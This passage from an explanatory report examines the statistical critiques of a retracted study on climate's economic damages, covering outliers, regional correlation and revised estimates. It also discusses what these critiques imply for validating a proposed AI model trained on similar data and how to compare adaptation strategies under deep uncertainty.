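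Economists had some warning that extreme records were a problem in this field. In *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures*, Pretis, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found 81 outliers in a dataset of countries, compared with the 7 they would expect by chance. They said measurement errors and the collapse of the Soviet Union might explain them.

### Why 1,600 regions contain less information than they seem to

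The second critique would apply even if every record were correct. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, objected that Kotz and colleagues had treated regions of the same country as largely independent. Such regions share a currency, a government and trading partners, so a national recession affects many of them at once. Schötz found that the growth left unexplained by the equation had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country and about zero between regions of different countries.

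A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth when calculating an average:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The dataset has about 20 regions per country, so each country's regions provide about as much information as 1.5 independent observations (20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.65)). This illustrates why dividing countries into regions adds much less evidence than the number of records suggests, though the exact loss for a temperature effect also depends on how similar the regions' temperatures are.

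When Schötz allowed for these correlations, annual average temperature no longer had a statistically significant effect. Kotz and colleagues could distinguish the damage under high emissions from the damage under low emissions starting in 2049, but in Schötz's analysis the two remained indistinguishable until at least 2100. These data can't reliably measure the effect of warming on growth, because so much else affects growth, so the result doesn't mean that warming is harmless. The equation explained 25.5% of the variation in growth without any climate variables, and 29.1% with all of them.

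Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, added a control for long-term economic trends and allowed for correlations between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their revised estimate of the loss by mid-century was 17%, with a likely range of 6 to 31% instead of 11 to 29%. They planned to submit this version for peer review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

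The revision satisfied neither group of critics. Hsiang objected to changing the method along with the data, and Schötz said it still ignored strong correlations between distant regions of the same economy. The authors replied that correlations weaken with distance. Schötz's figures suggest that national borders matter more than distance. In the original analysis, regions of the same country had a correlation of 0.66 even when more than 1,000 kilometres apart, while closer regions in different countries had a correlation of only 0.17.

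EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* defends the field and argues that most journals would have asked for a correction rather than a retraction. Even so, the gap between 6% and 17% is large for a government deciding how much to spend on protection. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, used data from 1,659 regions and found that damage estimates are too low if they ignore differences in warming between seasons.

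### What this means for a model trained on similar data

The proposed model would learn from many more datasets than Kotz and colleagues used, so its developers would be less likely to notice a wrong conversion in one of them. A good check would be to repeat the training, leaving out a different country each time. That would take a lot of computation for a large neural network, but developers could try it on a small version first. They could also flag impossible values before training, such as an economy that shrinks by 90% in a year without a war.

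They would have to split the data carefully, too. Schötz tested whether climate variables helped predict growth in records left out of the fitting. The test favoured complicated equations with many climate variables when regions of one country could appear in both the fitting and test data, but simpler equations, often with no climate variables, when each country's regions were kept together. Shin and colleagues' split of ML-IAM's data has a similar weakness. A high score on such a test may reflect what the regions have in common rather than how well the model captures the effects of climate or policy on them.

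Connecting the domains would let an error spread further. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, had used the estimates by Kotz and colleagues in its long-term scenarios. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) said that most results on the shift to clean energy were unaffected because they didn't use the damage estimates. The exception was a run of the REMIND-MAgPIE IAM in which climate damage feeds back into the economy. Ou and colleagues want their model to capture this type of feedback, which carried the faulty estimates into projections that would otherwise have been unaffected. With separate models, users could at least identify which results depended on the retracted paper, but they would probably have to retrain a neural network trained on everything together to remove the error.

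### When nobody knows the odds

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a 40°C day in Seoul next summer because they have decades of measurements and can check their estimates against later summers. Nobody can estimate the chance that a parliament will repeal a carbon tax in 2041 this way, an example of what Ou and colleagues call deep uncertainty.

The revised range of 6 to 31% for climate damage assumes that the chosen equation is right, so it leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. AEI, a think tank critical of the central banks' scenarios, cites a paper in which 800 plausible equations gave results ranging from large economic gains to large losses. More computing can't show which equation will hold in a much warmer world.

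Governments can still compare strategies without knowing the odds. Suppose a country could spend 4% of its income on flood defences, cooling and other protection that would halve the damage from climate change. The total cost, as a share of income, would be:

| Strategy | If unprotected damage is 6% | If unprotected damage is 17% |
|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 6% | 17% |
| Protection | 4 + 3 = 7% | 4 + 8.5 = 12.5% |

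Protection costs one percentage point too much if the damage is low, but saves 4.5 points if it is high. It is the better choice on average if the chance of high damage is above 1 ÷ 5.5, or about 18%. The government only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that level, rather than estimate it precisely.

A fast AI model could make this comparison for thousands of strategies and futures, but the share of those futures with high damage would not be the probability of high damage.
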